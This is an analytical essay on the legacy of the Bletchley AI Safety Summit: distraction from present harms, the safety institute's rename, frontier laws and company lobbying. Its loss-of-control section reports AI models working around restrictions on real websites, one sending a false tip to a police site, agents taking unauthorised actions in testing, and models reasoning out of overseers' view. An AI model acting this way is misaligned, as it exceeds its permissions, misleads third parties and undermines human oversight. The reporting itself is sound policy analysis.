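Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 in the first study remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study just missed the usual threshold (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third study. But the third study had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the test in Britain, where the fall might matter most for judging Bletchley.

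In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is strong evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that talk of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rose when messages dealt with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

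The experiments measured how members of the public responded to a few headlines, not what ministers put on an agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the results by citing them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

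### Laws, money and the later summits

The evidence on institutions is weaker, and the evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, covered bias and the displacement of workers as well as AI-designed biological materials, so one government addressed both kinds of risk in a single document. On the summit's first day, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. After that spring's wave of stories about extinction, people searched Google for critics and organisations focused on present harms, including AI Now, about as often as before or more often.

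None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction stories, because ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI. But it is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that present harms lost attention and money outright. In Britain, future risks and present harms were treated less evenly. Mian told MPs that the new AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain the funding until the end of the decade. Britain passed no new law on the harms that Mittelstadt described.

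If talk of extinction kept present harms off the agenda, later summits should have paid more attention to those harms once that talk faded. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept to the Bletchley plan, with an interim version of the scientific report and safety frameworks from more companies. France then renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted it largely to investment.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction, while researchers met in hotels around the city to present work on security threats. But discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". According to a press report he cites, the United States insisted that the closing statement mention neither existential risk nor AI's environmental impact. The US and Britain both refused to sign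 the statement.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that Paris would continue the work of Bletchley, so this is a disappointed participant's account. Paris was also an imperfect test, because the American government had changed and economic competition had become the priority. Still, present harms did not gain attention when existential risk lost its place, as both gave way to growth. India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as inclusion, skills and access to computing resources. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against combining extreme risks and social harms there and wanted a separate process for each, the same division of labour that the British government had defended in 2023.

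### From Safety to Security

The clearest case of displacement came from the institute that Britain launched at Bletchley. Sunak had promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Clifford had told MPs fifteen months earlier that bias was a safety risk.

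Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms "if not in AISI", the government's AI institute. The technology secretary told the MPs' committee in a letter (Kyle, 2025) that the department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination. This repeated the 2023 argument that somebody else was handling the problem. Supporting new solutions is useful, but it gives no one the power to make a company or public body use them.

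The institute's new priorities, however, were weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not extinction. The crimes included fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which were already harming people. Peter Kyle also asked the institute to keep studying risks from the models themselves. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) accordingly addressed the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, a different problem from the one Kak had raised in 2023. The critics were right that an institution with a limited remit would drop some present harms, but national security explains the choice to drop bias better than talk of extinction does.

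### Which of the risks have appeared

In 2023, critics had some grounds for calling the Bletchley risks speculative. Clifford told MPs that the models of that time posed relatively little danger, and described their use in a large cyberattack or a biological attack as an open question. Some commentators still thought the danger remote in mid-2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomed the shift at Paris, arguing that resources were limited, progress had slowed and AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. The point about resources still holds, but the forecast now looks poor. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work the month before, under human supervision.

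Expert opinion does not divide neatly into present and future harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who each picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random selection would have given each risk 12.5%. The leading concern was a subject at Bletchley and the second was close to Kak's, but neither came close to a majority.

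AI-assisted cyberattacks are no longer speculative. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Outside testing, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

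This shows the organisers were right to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, which have become a present harm within three years. It also fits Martin's warning, since the damage comes from a growing number of ordinary attacks on ordinary weaknesses.

For biological weapons the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved since then, and the companies' own assessments have become more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude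 Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. The risk is more credible than in 2023 but still a forecast, because a threshold is a company's judgement about what a model might contribute, and reaching it does not mean that anyone has used the model for an attack.

"Loss of control" can mean either small failures or a permanent catastrophe. The catastrophe has not happened, and no experiment can show how likely it is, but small failures have begun. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without the visible reasoning that overseers rely on to check what a model is doing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should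 have stopped. The company judged the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so people could still intervene. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it.

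## Whether the summit's approach strengthened the leading AI companies

Kak makes two claims about corporate power, and they need different evidence. The first is that building ever larger models concentrates power whatever governments do, because few companies can pay for it. The second is that an agenda built around frontier risk adds to that power by letting those companies shape the rules. Only the second is a criticism of the summit, because the summit did not affect the price of the chips needed to build large models.

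### Concentration without a summit

The organisers accepted much of the claim about scale. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that very few companies had the capital, talent and data to train the largest models, all of them in the United States, London or China. He said the summit's big unanswered questions included whether "this sort of market concentration" was right and, if not, what to do about it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* also warned that advanced AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". None of the summit's main results addressed Clifford's question.

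Industry's role in AI research had been growing for years before the summit. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of this trend. At two leading machine-learning conferences, the share of papers with a big-tech author rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020.

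The markets for chips and cloud services have stayed concentrated since the summit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. Britain's competition regulator found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of what British customers spent on cloud infrastructure, which includes ordinary computing as well as AI. In a 2026 article listed by the AI Now Institute, Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari link Europe's hopes of independence in AI to its dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

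There has been more competition in models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released a model called V3 in December 2024 that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research and the purchase of chips. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The MPs expect these models to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to access.

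DeepSeek is evidence against a simple version of Kak's argument, in which only the richest companies can build a strong model. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, so its success did little to reduce the power of the companies that supply the hardware. New entrants do not always last, either. Inflection AI was one of the nine developers that joined Sunak at the summit, and within five months Microsoft had hired two of its three founders and most of its staff.

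### How rules about frontier risk could help the leading firms

The simplest way for companies to gain an advantage is to be treated as the experts. If the main dangers lie inside unreleased models, ministers have to ask the developers what those dangers are and which tests would find them. The UK government did this before Bletchley when it encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records, so the companies drafted the first accounts of good practice.

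One counterargument is that Britain set up its institute to reduce this dependence. Mian told MPs that relying solely on the companies "gives us some pause for thought", given their commercial reasons to hurry. The institute has since been willing to embarrass them. In August 2026 its testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Public expertise makes the government less reliant on the companies, but only as long as the testers can get access to the models.

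Licences could also help large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A start-up needs lawyers, auditors and secure computers just as a large firm does, but has far less revenue to pay for them. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. A licence might also protect its holder from blame, as Myers West worried in 2023.

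Legislators can avoid most of the cost problem by applying a rule only to very large models or very rich companies, so that only the leading firms pay directly. A growing company will eventually reach the threshold, and a small one may pay indirectly through the price of a large firm's model, but the rule would then mainly favour smaller firms over the leading ones.

Limits on openly released models would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones, since customers who could no longer download a model would have to rent one. Clifford told MPs that open release was among the hardest subjects at the summit. Its supporters valued transparency and did not want a few American companies to control the technology. Its opponents called it "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. They are right about that, though their argument also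 serves the closed companies' interests. The organisers invited Mistral, a young French company, partly as an advocate of open models. Participants agreed no limits on open release.

Voluntary commitments help companies by taking the place of law. A government can point to a promise as evidence that it has acted, while the company keeps control of the terms. Clifford acknowledged this weakness in the testing agreement: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." A company can benefit in this way without strict rules that burden its rivals, as long as it faces none itself.

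People who feared that advanced AI could wipe out humanity also made the charge of capture, and if that danger is real, capture makes it worse. One of them, Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI start-up Conjecture, accused the leading companies of trying to capture the summit. ControlAI, which campaigns on the same danger, wants Britain to turn its institute into an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

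Kak wanted binding rules, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of regulatory capture as a reason against central government regulation. It argues that frontier companies could gain influence over a central regulator without any corruption, and that professions threatened by AI, such as medicine and law, might do so as well. Evidence of capture alone cannot show which remedy is better, because a weak state leaves companies in charge by default.

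### How far companies kept the testing agreement

The agreement started poorly. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Politico reported in the spring of 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. This was not clearly a broken promise, because the Bletchley statement did not commit any company to submit a particular model, and that vagueness benefited the companies.

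Cooperation improved later in 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But in March 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information and gave the model to the institute only afterwards. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of violating the commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

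*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company had kept from the public. But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times, which broke the story, called this a first for a major model, but that is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases of Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

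Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026) quotes the reason, "because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* and note that the institute has no legal power to compel access.

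Kak was right in 2023 to call the voluntary consensus fragile. But in 2026 the threat to it came from a government as well as from companies, and the Bletchley speech hardly discussed that kind of power. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not have forced an American company to disobey the US government, and the company might have chosen to stay out of the British market.

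### Whether law replaced the agreement

Mian told British MPs a week after the summit that the government saw no need for an AI bill, because it had no evidence that existing regulators lacked powers. The Labour government elected in July 2024 accepted that AI-specific legislation was necessary, promised to consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and said it would give the institute a legal basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

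More than two years after that election, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model, require incident reports and halt a deployment. The committee objected that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

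Ministers have given several reasons for waiting to legislate. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but that the institute already had access to recent models before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) thought this overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but the state does not forbid the training.

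In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that a new clause in a cybersecurity bill would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But at the end of November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

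Reynolds also rejected compulsory outside testing before release. According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), he argued that Britain depended on the most advanced American systems and should avoid measures that made them harder to obtain. This is the best British evidence for Kak's view that concentration limits what governments dare to do. A minister may hold back for fear of losing access to a product, even if its makers never lobby him.

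The summit could be partly responsible for the lack of an AI law. When asked about legislation in July, the minister Narayan cited voluntary access, which shows how voluntary commitments can take the place of legislation. But the government had preferred to leave AI to existing regulators since March 2023, before Sunak announced the summit, and Labour promised a law after the summit. Dependence on American technology would have been a reason for delay even without the summit.

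The European Union and two American states did pass laws. The table compares them with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, liability for severe harm | Vetoed, September 2024 |
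| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All such models, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | For the largest: evaluate and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Applied from August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Signed, September 2025 |
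| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed, December 2025 |

None of the three laws requires a licence to develop a model or bans open release, and their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard estimate from model size and data, which is well below even the European threshold. The record since Bletchley therefore gives little support to the fear that frontier rules would shut out small competitors. Open models may still face limits, since the British MPs want stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

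The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points to another weakness in these laws, warning that the European reporting duty depends on an uncertain definition, so regulators may not hear about incidents they need to know about. The laws also owe little to the summit. The European Commission proposed its act in 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. The American laws share Bletchley's emphasis on catastrophic risk, but that idea was already circulating before the summit.

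### What the companies lobbied for

The response to California's SB 1047 suggests that the leading companies did not want strict frontier rules as a barrier against rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and not on whether they were used in high-risk settings. At Bletchley, Kak had made a similar point about context to argue for stronger regulation.

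A month before the veto, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University had warned that technology companies would fight practical controls of either kind. Toner had been on OpenAI's board until its crisis in November 2023. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) cites as an example a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner argued that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms were helping lobbyists by fighting each other.

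Arnold and Toner proposed measures that both groups could support for their own reasons. These included more technical expertise in government, better ways to measure what AI systems can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability. The measures would give regulators more power over the companies, but they include no competition policy, so someone who shared Kak's main concern would still find them incomplete.

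The fight over state AI laws in 2025 confirmed their warning. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to adopt it, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban's opponents also included child-safety campaigners, Republican state officials and technology critics. "It's creating solidarities that maybe didn't exist before," Kak said of public anxiety about AI, in comments excerpted by the AI Now Institute.

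The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes how Congressional Republicans tried to revive the ban in a defence bill that November. When that failed too, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* had already described a "total reversal" in the federal position, with regulation now portrayed as an obstacle to innovation.

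Sam Altman's position changed in the same direction. In 2023 he suggested to senators that the government license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Either the earlier proposal was sincere and the company's interests or beliefs changed, or it was insincere and carried little risk because no law was close. In either case, OpenAI did not get a licensing system that protected it.

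Anthropic is the best remaining example of a leading company that supported frontier rules. It endorsed SB 53, which required many things it was already doing, such as publishing a safety framework. A law like that adds little work for a prepared company and forces its less careful rivals to catch up. But those rivals were also very large companies, and the public benefited because the law made binding what companies had previously only promised.

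Both sides then spent money on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wanted a single national framework to replace differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta created its own groups for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Most of this money opposed the kind of state law that frontier-risk campaigners wanted, although the companies do not form a single lobby.

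Research on capture had already pointed to this outcome. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, more than named any other. The interviews record the experts' expectations and do not measure influence. Even so, the first two fears describe much of what happened in Washington, and the third resembles the critics' complaint about the Bletchley agenda.

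Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of regulatory capture in news coverage of large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and compared them with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can show how companies try to influence policy, but not what a government would otherwise have done. There is little reason to think that Bletchley mattered in the American case, because companies facing new costs and liability would have fought SB 1047 and sought to override state laws without it.
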